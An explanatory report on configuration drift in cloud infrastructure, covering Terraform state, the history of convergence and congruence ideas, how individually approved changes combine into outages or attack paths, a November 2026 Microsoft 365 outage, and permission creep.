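# Configuration drift: how small automated changes to infrastructure add up to insecure or fragile systems

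## What infrastructure configuration is and what it means for it to drift

The configuration of a computer system is the group of settings, separate from program code, that control how its machines, networks, permissions and services behave. These settings include which addresses may connect to a database, the size of a server, the version of its operating system and the list of people who may delete its backups. Organisations change them all the time, by hand and by machine, and most of the changes are small. Engineers call it configuration drift when these changes move a running system away from what its owners intended or wrote down. Drift may leave a server that nobody can rebuild, or a database open to the whole internet, even though no single change looked dangerous.

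Suppose a small web shop rents all its infrastructure from a cloud provider, a company such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) that lets customers create machines and networks by sending requests to a programming interface. The shop's private network contains two web servers, web-1 and web-2, and a database of customers' orders. A firewall rule allows only the two web servers to connect to the database. An access role, which is a set of permissions assigned to the servers, lets them read the product photographs in a storage area and do nothing else.

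### Declared state and actual state

The owner could set all this up by clicking through the provider's web console. Many organisations write the configuration down in text files instead and leave it to a tool to create what the files describe, a practice that engineers call infrastructure as code (IaC). The files sit in a version control system, which keeps every past version together with who changed it and, with luck, why. In *Challenges and Principles*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject for the publisher O'Reilly, Kief Morris treats that system as the source of truth for what the infrastructure should be. In a simplified notation, the shop's firewall rule might look like this:

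```
database_firewall:
  port: 5432
  allow_from: [web-1, web-2]
```

Files of this sort are the declared state. The actual state is the settings currently in force at the provider, and it is surprisingly hard to determine. *Automated Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Reconciliation with AI Agents* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2025) explains that the cloud has no central list of what a customer is running. Each resource has to be queried separately, and one has to know that it exists before querying it. This is a nuisance with six resources, and the real projects used in the paper's tests had from tens of resources to more than a thousand.

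Terraform, a HashiCorp tool that had 62% of the IaC market in 2025 by Yang and colleagues' figure, also keeps a record called the state file. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* gives the reasons. The file maps each resource's name in the code, such as web-1 for a server, to the provider's identifier for it, such as i-abcd1234. It records the dependencies between resources, so that when someone deletes a server from the code, Terraform can still work out the order in which to remove things. It also caches the last known settings of every resource. Terraform normally refreshes this cache before doing anything, but each query takes hundreds of milliseconds and providers limit how many a customer may send, so large users often turn the refresh off. Terraform then compares their code with cached settings that may no longer match the real ones.

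A change to the shop goes through two steps, plan and apply. Suppose an engineer adds a third web server to the files and runs the plan command. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform then reads the current settings of the resources it manages, compares them with the code, and lists the actions that would make them match. Here, it would list one server to create and one firewall rule to extend. A colleague can read the list and object before Terraform changes anything. When the engineer runs the apply command, Terraform carries out the actions. HashiCorp warns that if something else changes between the review and the apply, the effect may differ from what the reviewer saw. This warning matters more in busier systems.

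Engineers can also make out-of-band changes, which are changes made through the console, a command line or a script without touching the files. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider and heard ordinary reasons for doing this. During an outage, there is no time to edit code. Someone tuning performance wants to try ten values in an hour without writing and deploying code for each. Someone chasing a bug turns on extra logging and means to turn it off later. These changes are legitimate, but they cause problems when nobody copies them back into the code.

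Besides people, *RIVA* (Abuzakuk, Crijns and colleagues, 2026) identifies automatic software updates as a source of gaps, along with bugs in the provisioning tools that leave a resource half configured without reporting an error. With these bugs, the gap exists from the moment the resource is created.

Terraform acts when someone runs it, whereas a controller is a program that repeatedly compares the desired state with the actual state and acts to close any gap. *Controllers*, a page in the manual for Kubernetes, a widely used system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, uses the example of a thermostat, which keeps turning the heating on or off to maintain the temperature a person has set. In the shop, a controller might start a replacement whenever a web server fails. Kubernetes runs many controllers at the same time, each managing one aspect of the cluster, and its designers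 accept that the cluster as a whole may never reach a stable state.

### Where the idea came from

Concern about machines departing from their intended settings is older than the cloud. In the 1990s Mark Burgess wrote CFEngine, a program that ran on each machine and kept its settings in order. Burgess (1998), in *Computer Immunology*, credited it with "converging semantics". The administrator describes how the machine should look, and once it looks that way CFEngine does nothing more. In a later article, *Testable System Administration*, Burgess expressed this as a rule. If *d* is the desired state and *C* is the repair operation, then *C*(*s*) = *d* for any starting state *s*, and *C*(*d*) = *d*. Running the repair twice therefore has the same effect as running it once, a property mathematicians call idempotence. Burgess compares reaching the desired state from any starting state to using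 a satellite navigator, which takes a destination and works out a new route when a road is closed.

Steve Traugott and Lance Brown, two practitioners, did not think this went far enough. In *Why Order Matters* (2002), they called an infrastructure divergent when its live machines move away from any baseline. Their quick test was to compare how staff make a change on running machines, how the same change gets into the build for new machines, and how it reaches machines that were switched off that day. If these methods differ, the infrastructure is probably divergent. The causes they listed included hurried manual fixes and two automatic agents working on the same machine, so automation was already a suspected cause in 2002.

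Traugott and Brown define convergence as movement back towards a baseline, and they considered CFEngine the best tool for it. They objected that the baseline never covers the whole machine. Nobody can tell whether differences in the files outside it will break a future change, so nobody can tell when convergence is complete. They wanted congruence, in which every production machine matches a complete description of its disk. They test for it by asking how the staff would rebuild their oldest and most complicated machine if it were destroyed. In a congruent infrastructure, the staff could replay years of administrators' work in an hour, unattended. Traugott and Brown argue that the cheapest way to achieve congruence is to make the same changes in the same order on every machine.

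Burgess argued that the order in which rules are applied need not matter if each rule governs a setting independent of the rest. He conceded that real systems meet this condition only in part, because software packages tie many settings together. Traugott and Brown, on the other side, did not have strong evidence either. They relied on their own consulting experience and a calculated cost curve, and they had their own tool to recommend. But both sides accepted that a tool maintains only what someone has described to it, and that point has held up well. According to *Configuration Synchronization* (2013), teams put nearly all their effort into defining the 5 to 20% of a server that matters most to them and leave the rest at the defaults.

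The phrase "configuration drift" appears in slides from SNIA, a storage industry association, titled *How to Eliminate Configuration Drift Risk* (2010). In *Configuration Drift*, Morris (2012) used it to mean that running servers become less and less alike as people patch and adjust them. He was unsure whether he had coined the phrase or picked it up from the makers of Puppet, a configuration tool in the tradition of CFEngine.

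Martin Fowler's *Snowflake Servers* (2012) describes a snowflake server as one that has had so many manual changes that nobody can reproduce it or say which of its settings matter. Morris writes in his book that he ran one. It was the only production machine that could run a certain client's application on the newer version of Perl, and the team was terrified of touching it. Fowler's remedy, in *Phoenix Server* (2012), was to destroy servers at regular intervals and rebuild them from a recorded recipe, so that no unrecorded change survives the next rebuild. *Immutable Server* extends this approach so that staff never modify a running server and only replace it.

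The term has since shifted from meaning a mismatch between servers to meaning a mismatch between code and the infrastructure built from it, as Morris observes in a 2021 post on the website Infrastructure as Code, which he revised in January 2025. Vendors define drift in the newer sense. AWS considers a resource to have drifted if any of its actual property values differs from the expected one, and HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* likewise compares real infrastructure with the code.

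The newer meaning of drift excludes some differences that the older one covered. Many teams keep a separate copy of the code for each environment, one for testing and one for production, and the copies grow apart when an engineer makes a fix in production and never carries it over to the test copy. Morris calls the result "Snowflakes as Code". It is clearly drift under the older meaning, but it may not be under the newer one, because each environment matches its own copy.

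### A gap, or a bad configuration with no gap

Suppose an order gets stuck at two in the morning. The on-call engineer opens the provider's console, adds "any address on the internet" to the sources that the shop's firewall rule allows to reach the database, and fixes the order. The file still lists only web-1 and web-2, but the rule in force now allows any address. This is divergence drift, a gap between declared and actual state. The next plan will show the extra entry, and the next apply will remove it.

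In the other story, the change is made through the file instead of the console. A contractor has to load old orders into the database from outside, and a developer proposes adding the same entry to the file for a week. A colleague approves, Terraform applies the change, the contractor finishes, and no one remembers to remove the entry. The database is as exposed as in the first story, but the file now matches the rule, so a Terraform plan shows no changes to make. This report uses the term "declared-state decay" for this condition, in which the written configuration has itself become insecure or fragile through changes that people approved, leaving no gap for a drift detector to find.

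Comparing code with reality doesn't show whether the code itself is secure, as HashiCorp's tutorial *Manage resource drift* illustrates. The reader's code creates a server with a firewall group that accepts remote logins on port 22 from any address. The reader then uses the command line to swap in a different group, which opens port 8080 instead, and Terraform reports the swap. The reader adds the new group to the code and applies it, which leaves the server open to the world on both ports, with code and reality in full agreement. Terraform never flags the open login port, because the code specifies it. In one respect the drifted server was safer, since the swap had closed port 22 and the repair reopened it. This does no harm in the exercise, where logging in takes a key and the reader deletes the server at the end. In the shop, if an engineer removed the contractor's leftover entry by hand,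 the next apply would restore it.

The tutorial also shows that one condition can turn into the other. A gap can be closed by changing the infrastructure back to match the code or by changing the code to match the infrastructure. If the shop's staff changed the code to match the two-in-the-morning entry, the warning would stop, but divergence drift would have become declared-state decay.

Not every difference between the code and the running infrastructure is a problem. Many services run an autoscaler, a controller that adds servers when traffic rises, and each time it does so the number of servers departs from the number in the code, as the owners intended. In *Demo: tfdrift*, Bhagvanthakur (2026) introduced 62 changes into a trial environment of 847 AWS resources to test a tool that ranks drift. Of these, 34 were autoscaling events and only 8 involved security. Bhagvanthakur chose this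 mix, so it does not show how often each kind of change occurs in practice. The paper also cites a 2024 report by the drift-tool vendor Firefly, which claims that two thirds of organisations see measurable drift every week. Much of that drift may come from automation working as designed.

### What counts as an automated change

In these stories, people made every change to the shop's firewall. In a larger system, programs make many of the changes, and those programs differ in which state they write to.

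The simplest form of automation is a script. An administrator who needs the same edit on three hundred servers writes a loop that logs in to each one and makes it. Such a script changes actual state directly, and Traugott and Brown named scripts that push changes out to machines as a common source of divergence. Scheduled jobs run without anyone present. Infrastructure as Code's *Models for server updates* describes the usual arrangement, in which Puppet or Chef re-applies the recorded settings to every server each hour, overwriting manual changes to anything those settings cover. Controllers do similar work continuously, and when several govern the same resource, they can undo one another's changes.

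Other programs edit the declared state. Yang and colleagues built one, NSync, which reads the provider's log of every request, uses a language model to infer what an engineer changed outside the code, and drafts a patch to update the code to match. They designed it on the assumption that the engineer meant the change and wants to keep it. With a bot of this kind, whoever reviews the patch has to judge whether the change was wise.

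The newest kind of automation is the operations agent, a language-model system that can run commands or call interfaces that change infrastructure, and that chooses each command based on the result of the last one. Abuzakuk and colleagues use two closely related agents only for checking. One decides which property of the infrastructure to verify, and the other writes and runs the diagnostic commands. An agent with cloud credentials and access to the code can change either the running infrastructure or the code that describes it. If asked to let the contractor into the database, it might send a request straight to the provider, creating a difference between the two that will appear in the next plan. It might instead edit the file and get the change approved, which would leave no difference.

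## Why changes that are safe one at a time can fail together

The contractor's entry in the shop's firewall file was a bad change from the start, and a stricter reviewer would have refused it. But some failures happen even though every change behind them could pass a careful review. The damage comes from how the changes interact with one another, or with conditions that nobody considered when approving the changes.

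### How harmless changes combine

Some properties depend on the whole configuration rather than on any single line. Suppose the shop keeps its two web servers in different data centres so that one power cut cannot stop both. An engineer moves web-1 to a cheaper data centre in the north, and a month later a colleague moves web-2 there for the same reason. Either move alone would have been safe, but after both, one power cut can stop both servers. The second reviewer could have caught this by checking the configuration that the move would produce. But the proposed change is a single line about web-2, and perhaps nobody wrote down the rule that the servers must be in different data centres. Access permissions combine in a similar way, forming chains that the next section describes.

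A reviewer who tests the right property may still test it on an outdated configuration. Suppose traffic falls in January and two engineers both start work from Monday's files. One proposes retiring web-1 because web-2 can carry the winter traffic alone, and the other proposes retiring web-2 because web-1 can. Each change is safe given Monday's files, and their colleagues approve both. The edits touch different lines, so the version control system merges them without a conflict, and the shop ends up with no web servers. Database engineers call this fault write skew. Two transactions read the same data, each alters a different part of it, and together they break a rule that each had checked. HashiCorp's warning about changes that land between a plan and its apply also concerns the delay between checking a change and putting it into effect. If a team merges fifty changes a day and approval takes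 a day, about fifty other changes will land during that delay.

Small changes can gradually use up spare capacity. Suppose the shop's database is busy 50% of the time at its daily peak, and each new feature adds two percentage points. A reviewer is unlikely to object to a two-point increase, but twenty-five of them would leave the database with no spare capacity at peak.

A server slows down well before it reaches full capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, with one server and requests arriving at random, the average time to handle a request is the time on an idle machine divided by (1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the time the server is busy. Requests take on average twice as long at 50% busy as on an idle machine, ten times as long at 90%, and twenty times as long at 95%. Going from 50% to 55% therefore lengthens the average by about a tenth, while going from 90% to 95% doubles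 it. The last change before the slowdown looks like the cause, even though it used no more capacity than the ones before it.

Small changes can also add up to a loss of redundancy, with less warning. If web-1 and web-2 are each 45% busy, either can take over when the other fails. At 55% each, the remaining server would need to handle 110% of its capacity. Nothing visible happens when the load passes 50%, so the shop's customers notice the problem only when a server next fails.

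A latent defect is a fault that does no harm until particular conditions occur together. For example, an engineer limits a database to 100 simultaneous connections in March, when two web servers use 30 each. On a sale day in November, the autoscaler adds two more servers, which raises demand to 120 connections, and customers' orders start to fail. The limit had been harmless for eight months, and the autoscaler worked as intended. A test would have exposed the problem only if it had been run with four servers.

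Defects of this kind can also occur in the safeguards meant to stop bad changes. In the October 2025 outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud, a software defect let a faulty configuration through, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Microsoft blocked all further configuration changes, restored the last known good configuration in phases, and later added more validation and rollback controls.

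Temporary exceptions pile up because the person who adds one has an immediate reason to, but nobody has a reason to remove it on any particular day afterwards. If an organization grants one exception a week and forgets to remove one in ten, about ten will remain after two years. An engineer who finds one by then cannot easily tell whether something depends on it, so leaving it in place is safer for the engineer, though probably not for the organization.

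Automating the cleanup has risks of its own. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes an automated job at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects web traffic, meant to remove unused blocks of internet addresses that customers had brought to its network. In February 2026, the job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every block. It withdrew about 1,100 of them, roughly a quarter of the total, and the disruption lasted six hours. This failure came from a single automated change that was harmful on its own, and had little to do with accumulation. Any assessment of risk has to include such changes too.

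### The arithmetic of changes and pairs

Suppose each change has a 0.1% chance of causing harm by itself, and that the changes are independent, meaning that the outcome of one has no bearing on the outcome of another. The chance that a single change does no harm is 0.999, so the chance that *n* changes all do no harm is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − 0.999^*n*

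which comes to about 9.5% for 100 changes and 63% for 1,000. A reviewer who is right 999 times in a thousand has an excellent record, and an organisation that makes a thousand changes a month with such reviewers should still expect about one failure a month.

The expected number of harmful pairs of changes grows faster than the number of changes. Among *n* changes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so a hundred changes make 4,950 pairs and a thousand make 499,500, about a hundred times as many. If one pair in a million is harmful, the expected number of harmful pairs is about 0.005 among 100 changes and 0.5 among 1,000.

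| Changes | Chance that at least one is harmful alone | Expected number harmful alone | Pairs | Expected harmful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1 | 4,950 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 499,500 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 | 49,995,000 | 50 |

At these rates, harmful pairs become as common as harmful single changes at about 2,000 changes, and more common beyond that. A small organisation can reasonably focus on checking each change well, but in a large one, better checks of single changes have a limited effect. If reviewers became ten times as good at spotting changes that are harmful alone, the expected number of failures from such changes would fall from 1 to 0.1 per 1,000 changes. The expected number of harmful pairs would stay at 0.5, because nobody is checking pairs. The number of three-change combinations grows even faster, reaching about 166 million for 1,000 changes.

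The 0.1% and one-in-a-million rates are round numbers chosen to make the growth visible, and a real organisation's rates could be far higher or lower. The shape of the growth is more trustworthy than the values, but it depends on an assumption of independence that fails in several ways.

Changes often share a cause. Suppose an organisation makes 1,000 changes, each with a 0.1% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, the chance of at least one is 63%. If all the changes come from one template with a 0.1% chance of being faulty, the chance of any failure is only 0.1%, but all 1,000 changes then fail together. The expected number of faulty changes is one in both cases, but the shared template concentrates the risk in a rare, very large incident instead of many small ones. Automation makes this pattern more likely, because a mistake in one program is repeated everywhere it runs.

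Some pairs of changes are also more likely to interact than others. A new photograph on the shop's home page and a longer backup schedule will almost never interact, while two edits to the same firewall might well. Most of the danger therefore comes from changes to the same or connected parts, and separating the parts reduces it. If an organisation divides its 1,000 changes evenly among ten systems that truly cannot affect one another, each system has 4,950 pairs, and the total falls from 499,500 to 49,500. With the same one-in-a-million rate, the expected number of harmful pairs falls to 0.05.

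*n* is also hard to count. It should leave out changes that later ones have reversed or replaced, since these can no longer combine with anything, but it should include changes by other organisations. Missouri S&T's *Microsoft 365 services degraded* (2026), a repost of a Microsoft notice, reports that several Microsoft 365 services had connection trouble for 27 minutes on 8 April 2026 after an external network provider changed its configuration. No review inside Microsoft would have covered that change.

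Finally, a harmful pair of changes may remain in the configuration for months after approval before traffic or a hardware failure triggers an outage.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Exchange Online handles email for Microsoft 365, a subscription service that also includes chat and document storage. On Thursday 12 November 2026, at 16:20 UTC, customers around the world began losing access to their mailboxes. The effects lasted until 16:10 UTC the next day, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026). Microsoft issued a preliminary report on 15 November and replaced it on 20 November with a final one, which differs on one point relevant to this subject.

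To fix an earlier problem, Microsoft in July updated the gateway servers that carry connections to Exchange Online and many of its other services. It released the update in stages over several weeks and saw no issues, according to the preliminary report quoted in Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). The update then ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble.

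The update contained a defect that appeared only under heavy load. It caused lock contention, in which many processes wait for the same locked resource and the queue grows until the server stops answering. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contention was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and that Microsoft's load tests had concentrated on weaker machines with fewer cores. Microsoft's final *Post Incident Report* (2026) adds that the defect occurred only in a configuration that Exchange Online used and was absent from the standard Windows deployment.

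Three conditions then combined. The first was that traffic from Teams, the chat and meetings service, moved to a different gateway system about 15 hours before the outage. Teams can run through either of two independent gateway systems, and after a problem it switched automatically to the one that Exchange Online also used. This increased the load on that system and changed the load pattern, and isolated servers began to fail in some regions.

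Meanwhile, part of the gateway was out of service. According to Information Age, the preliminary report attributed the loss of nearly 14% of capacity to an unrelated issue from the day before. Microsoft's final report attributes it to planned maintenance. If the load spread evenly, losing 14% of the servers would have given each remaining one about 16% more work.

The third condition was the daily peak in North American traffic. As servers started to lock up, Microsoft's traffic management moved users from unresponsive servers to healthy ones, as it normally does. The healthy servers had the same defect, so the extra load made them lock up too. Within two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers had stopped responding. Spread evenly across the remaining servers, the ordinary load would have been more than five times what each normally carried. Microsoft had divided its infrastructure into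 regional units with gaps between them to contain this sort of failure, but the gaps did not stop it because of what the company, quoted in Information Age, called "a separate issue".

Engineers took about three hours to establish that overall traffic had not risen and that the load on each server was high because so many others were missing. Restarting servers helped little because waiting requests overwhelmed each one as soon as it came back. The automated recovery system had not been built for a failure this broad. Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the preliminary report's explanation that Exchange Online could not move to the other gateway "for scale reasons". At 07:20 UTC on Friday, 15 hours after the start, engineers began rolling out a new update that restored the affected code's earlier behaviour, and they brought servers back in batches.

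Microsoft's account doesn't quite support treating this as a textbook case of small changes adding up. The company describes the three conditions in combination as "within normal operating parameters" and says they would have caused no disruption without the defect. On that account, the system had enough spare capacity for maintenance, a failover and a daily peak at once, and small changes had not gradually used it up. One faulty update was already in place, and the conditions of an ordinary busy Thursday triggered the defect. Microsoft has an interest in presenting its margins as adequate, and outsiders cannot check them, but nothing in the published record contradicts its account.

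The outage is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a change can pass its tests and a staged release, run for three months, and still bring down most of a global service when routine events coincide. A reviewer would have had little reason to refuse the maintenance or the Teams failover, which was automatic anyway. Redistributing traffic protects the service when a few servers fail for unrelated reasons, but this time it spread the damage because the servers shared a fault and their failures were not independent.

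One incident is not enough to establish whether risk rises with the number of changes. The outage also wasn't configuration drift in the usual sense. Microsoft had deliberately installed the July update on the servers, so comparing their declared and actual state would have revealed no discrepancy that explained the outage. And the defect was in program code, although only a particular configuration exposed it.

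### How many outages begin with a change

Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who founded the Google team that keeps the company's services running, wrote in the opening chapter of *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that roughly 70% of outages were due to changes in a live system. A companion volume, *The Site Reliability Workbook* (2018), breaks down outages by trigger, using reviews that Google staff wrote after incidents between 2010 and 2017. Releases of new program versions triggered 37% of the outages, releases of new configuration triggered 31%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

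In *Evolve or Die* (2016), Ramesh Govindan and colleagues reported a compatible result for networks. They analysed more than 100 high-impact failures in Google's data centres and the long-distance networks connecting them, and found that many occurred during a management operation, such as an upgrade.

These figures are strong evidence that changes deserve attention, but we can't calculate the 0.1% in the arithmetic above from them without also knowing how many changes caused no outage. If Google had 100 outages and changes caused 70 of them, the share would be 70% whether it made ten thousand changes or a million, but the risk per change would be 0.7% in the first case and 0.007% in the second.

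The network result also calls for caution because large networks undergo management operations much of the time. If an operation were in progress 60% of the time, about 60% of failures would coincide with one even if operations caused none of them. All of these numbers come from one company that had invested heavily in surviving hardware failures, which lowers the share of outages due to hardware and raises the share due to everything else. A company with less protection against hardware failures would probably see a different mix.

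Counting outages by trigger can also miss delayed harm. Someone classifying the November outage this way might choose peak traffic, the Teams failover or reduced capacity as the trigger, and so leave the July update out of the count of outages due to changes. A count by underlying cause would include it. The Google breakdown may therefore understate the role of old changes, though it's unclear by how much.

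More recent material mostly consists of individual cases. Haranas lists major cloud outages of 2026 whose causes include drone strikes on data centres in the Middle East, a faulty underground power cable in London and a cooling failure in the eastern United States, alongside the Microsoft and Cloudflare incidents. The list is a journalist's selection of prominent events, so it doesn't show what share of outages changes cause, but it does show that many outages would still happen if configuration were managed perfectly. In the wider record, some outages were triggered by changes that no person chose to make at that moment. The Stack's *microsoft 365 outage redmond does the load balancing shuffle again* quotes a Microsoft review of an incident in its cloud for government customers, in which an "inadvertent automated key rotation" replaced a security key. The gateway for managing cloud services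 then couldn't fetch the policies it needed to evaluate access.

### The case for small, frequent changes

Many engineers would object that this counting leads to the wrong response. People who see changes as dangerous will naturally try to make fewer of them. In practice, that means saving changes up and releasing them together, which long experience suggests is worse than releasing them separately.

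Counting pairs of changes supports the objection. A hundred changes contain 4,950 pairs whether a team releases them together or one at a time. A batch introduces all the pairs at once, so if something breaks, any of the hundred changes could have caused it. When the team releases changes one at a time, the tenth adds nine new pairs and the fiftieth adds forty-nine. If something breaks right after the fiftieth, the team knows which change to undo, even if the fault lies in its combination with the twelfth. Small changes are also easier to read and test. The section on change approval discusses relevant research on software delivery.

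Govindan and colleagues drew a similar lesson from Google's network failures, even though many of those failures occurred during changes. They concluded that continuous, incremental change can make a network more robust if its operators also use safeguards such as several independent layers of defence. Leaving a network unchanged causes its own problems, because traffic keeps growing and staff lose practice at making changes.

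The advantage of being able to undo a small change depends on the harm appearing soon, as two Microsoft outages in 2026 illustrate. On 11 June, the company traced a failure across Microsoft 365 to a recent deployment and rolled it back. The failure lasted from 20:00 to 21:56 UTC, according to *MO1387691* (2026), a Microsoft service notice. The November outage took almost 24 hours. Constantin quotes Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive vice president, as saying that the normal tools for reversing a release could not quickly undo a defect introduced several months earlier. Engineers had to write a new update instead. The age of the change cannot account for the whole 22-hour difference, because the failures differed in other ways too, but it kept engineers from using the quickest remedy.

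When changes become safer and easier to make, people make more of them, which can increase the total number of failures. Suppose a team halves the risk of each change, from 0.1% to 0.05%, but makes 1,000 changes in the time it used to take to make 100. Its expected number of failures from single changes rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and the number of pairs of changes that could interact rises about a hundredfold. The team may still be better off if each failure now lasts minutes instead of a day, but that depends on the mix of faults, particularly how many stay hidden.

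Keeping each change small also doesn't limit their total effect. The shop's twenty-five features each took two points of database capacity, and each was easy to test and undo. Once the database is full, undoing the latest feature only brings it back to 98%, where requests in the simple queue model still take fifty times as long as on an idle machine. To get back to 80%, the shop would have to remove ten features that its customers now use, or buy a bigger database. All twenty-five features would have passed a limit of three points per change. A rule that peak load must not exceed 80% would have stopped the sixteenth, but someone has to measure the load on the whole database to enforce it.

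## How access rules and network exposure widen over time

Excess access is hard to notice because it doesn't stop anyone from working. Someone blocked by an overly strict firewall rule reports it within minutes, but when the firewall admits too many addresses, nobody has a reason to look. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025) write in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* that, in their experience at several companies, overly broad permissions often stay unnoticed for a long time, until a permissions review, a security exercise or a real attack reveals them.

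### How a system decides whether to allow a request

A traditional firewall holds an ordered list of rules. It compares each packet, a small unit of network traffic, with the first rule, then the second, and so on, and applies the first rule that matches. If none matches, a default applies, usually to deny. Suppose the shop's database sat behind such a firewall:

```
1  deny   office network   -> database
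2  allow  web-1, web-2     -> database
3  allow  office-pc-7      -> database
4  allow  web-1            -> database
   (anything else: deny)
```

The computer office-pc-7 belongs to the office network, so rule 1 blocks it before the firewall reaches rule 3. In *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005) call a rule shadowed if an earlier rule with a different action matches every packet that the rule would match. Rule 4 is redundant, meaning another rule already takes the same action on the same packets, so deleting it changes nothing. Rule 3 also has no effect while rule 1 is in place, but if an engineer later deletes rule 1, rule 3 will give office-pc-7 access that nobody approved that day.

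Al-Shaer and colleagues had 12 administrators write firewall rules to meet given security requirements. The task took about 40 rules for a single firewall and 90 for a network with three. Faults of this kind came to about 8% of the rules that experts wrote for the single firewall and 18% for the network. For beginners, the figures were 27% and 39%. Many of the faults were redundant rules, which waste effort but expose nothing. The administrators also started from an empty list, which is easier than adding to one that other people have edited for ten years.

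Cloud providers usually attach a simpler kind of firewall, which AWS calls a security group, to each resource. It contains only allow rules, and their order doesn't matter because traffic passes if it matches any of them. Adding a rule can therefore let more traffic in but never less. The shop's database_firewall file describes this kind of firewall.

An identity policy controls which actions a person or program may take, such as reading a file or deleting a server. According to AWS's *Evaluation logic*, AWS denies a request by default and allows it only if at least one statement allows it and none explicitly denies it. The order of the statements again doesn't matter. An administrator can also set a permissions boundary, which limits a user to the permissions that appear in both the boundary and the user's policies. AWS warns that removing the boundary may therefore increase what the user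 can do.

Adding an access rule is safer for the engineer than removing one, because a new allow rule in a security group or identity policy can't break a working connection, but deleting an existing rule can.

### Permission creep

Permission creep is the gradual build-up of permissions beyond what a person or program needs for current work. It happens when someone grants more permissions than necessary. It also happens when needs shrink, for example because an employee changes jobs or a program loses a feature, and nobody removes the permissions that are no longer needed.

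New access rules tend to be too broad because people add them in a hurry to get someone working again. *How Do System Administrators Resolve Access-Denied Issues in the Real World?* (Xu, Naing and colleagues, 2017) starts from anecdotal reports that administrators often grant too much when they fix access-denied problems. An administrator who doesn't know which of six permissions a program lacks can grant all six and close the ticket.

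A policy can also widen without anyone in the organisation editing it. Many policies use wildcards, such as "every action in the storage service", and when the provider adds an action to that service, the wildcard covers it too. Providers also write and maintain ready-made policies for their customers. *Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) describes how, in December 2021, AWS mistakenly added permission to read stored files to a policy meant to let its support service see only descriptive information about them. A customer comparing its own code with its settings would have been unlikely to notice the change.

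### Five approved changes

Suppose the shop also has a test network, separate from production, where developers try out new features on a machine called test-1. Over several months, the shop's staff propose five changes through the configuration files, and a colleague approves each.

First, an engineer links the test network to the production network so that test-1 can copy a sample of orders, with the customers' names removed. The copy fails because the database accepts connections only from web-1 and web-2, so the second change adds the test network's addresses to the database's firewall rule. The third change gives test-1 a public address so that a supplier can see a demonstration, and its firewall admits only the supplier's office. During the demonstration week, a developer has to fix something while travelling, so the fourth change opens test-1's login port to all addresses. The port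 is meant to be open for one night, but nobody closes it. The fifth change lets test-1's access role read the database password from the shop's secrets store, so that an engineer no longer has to type it in each time the copy runs.

| Change | What the reviewer checks | Why it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Link the two networks | Can test machines now reach the database? | No, its firewall still admits only web-1 and web-2 |
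| 2. Admit the test network's addresses to the database | Are any of the new addresses public? | No, all are private, and no test machine is reachable from outside |
| 3. Give test-1 a public address | Can strangers connect to it? | No, only the supplier's office can |
| 4. Open test-1's login port to all addresses | Does test-1 store customers' names? | No, and the port will close in the morning |
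| 5. Let test-1's role read the database password | Does the database accept connections from the internet? | No, only from private addresses |

Every answer in the table is correct. None of the changes opens the database to the internet, but after the fifth there is a path from the internet to the customers' orders:

```
internet
   |
   |  changes 3 and 4: public address, open login port
   v
test-1 ----- change 5: role may read -----> database password
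   |                                               |
   |  changes 1 and 2: linked networks,            |
   |  database admits test network                 |
   v                                               |
database <----------- attacker logs in with -------+
   |
   v
customers' orders
```

Anyone in the world can now try to break into test-1 by guessing a password, stealing a login key or exploiting a flaw in the login software. An attacker who succeeds can do whatever the machine's role allows, including reading the database password, and can then connect to the database from an address it accepts.

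The five changes could have come in any order, and whichever came last would have completed the path. Undoing any one of the first four would break it. Without the fifth, the attacker would still reach the database but would need to find the password elsewhere. Many experienced reviewers would object to change 5 because it puts a production password on a test machine. But the more obvious mistake, the forgotten login port, was already in the files by then, so it did not appear among the proposed edits. A drift detector would miss it too, because this is declared-state decay.

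Automated testing is an excellent way to catch a change that does something its author didn't intend. Xiang and colleagues built a tool that replays or generates requests to a web application before and after an access change and lists the requests whose outcome differs. They ran it on 193 publicly available configurations and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. In one, an administrator had blocked public access to database files ending in ".sql" but left a compressed copy ending in ".sql.gz" open to everyone. Such tests would be less help in the shop, where each change did what its author intended, apart from staying in place too long. A similar test of change 2 would list test-1's connection to the database as newly allowed, and the engineer would confirm that this was the purpose. Catching the problem at step five requires searching the whole graph for a path from the internet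 to the orders, which software can do.

### What researchers have measured

Organisations keep their firewall rules secret, so outsiders rarely get to study them. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Avishai Wool (2004) examined 37 rule sets collected from Check Point firewalls in 2000 and 2001. Wool checked each for 12 errors that break widely accepted guidelines, such as letting any kind of traffic in from outside. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. One firewall had a single error, and the rest had more.

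Wool also measured each rule set's complexity by adding the numbers of rules, named groups of addresses and machines, and pairs of network connections on the firewall. More complex rule sets had more errors, and the best-fitting curve for the number of errors was roughly ln(complexity) + 1.5. At the average complexity of 1,121, the curve gives 8.5 errors out of a possible 12.

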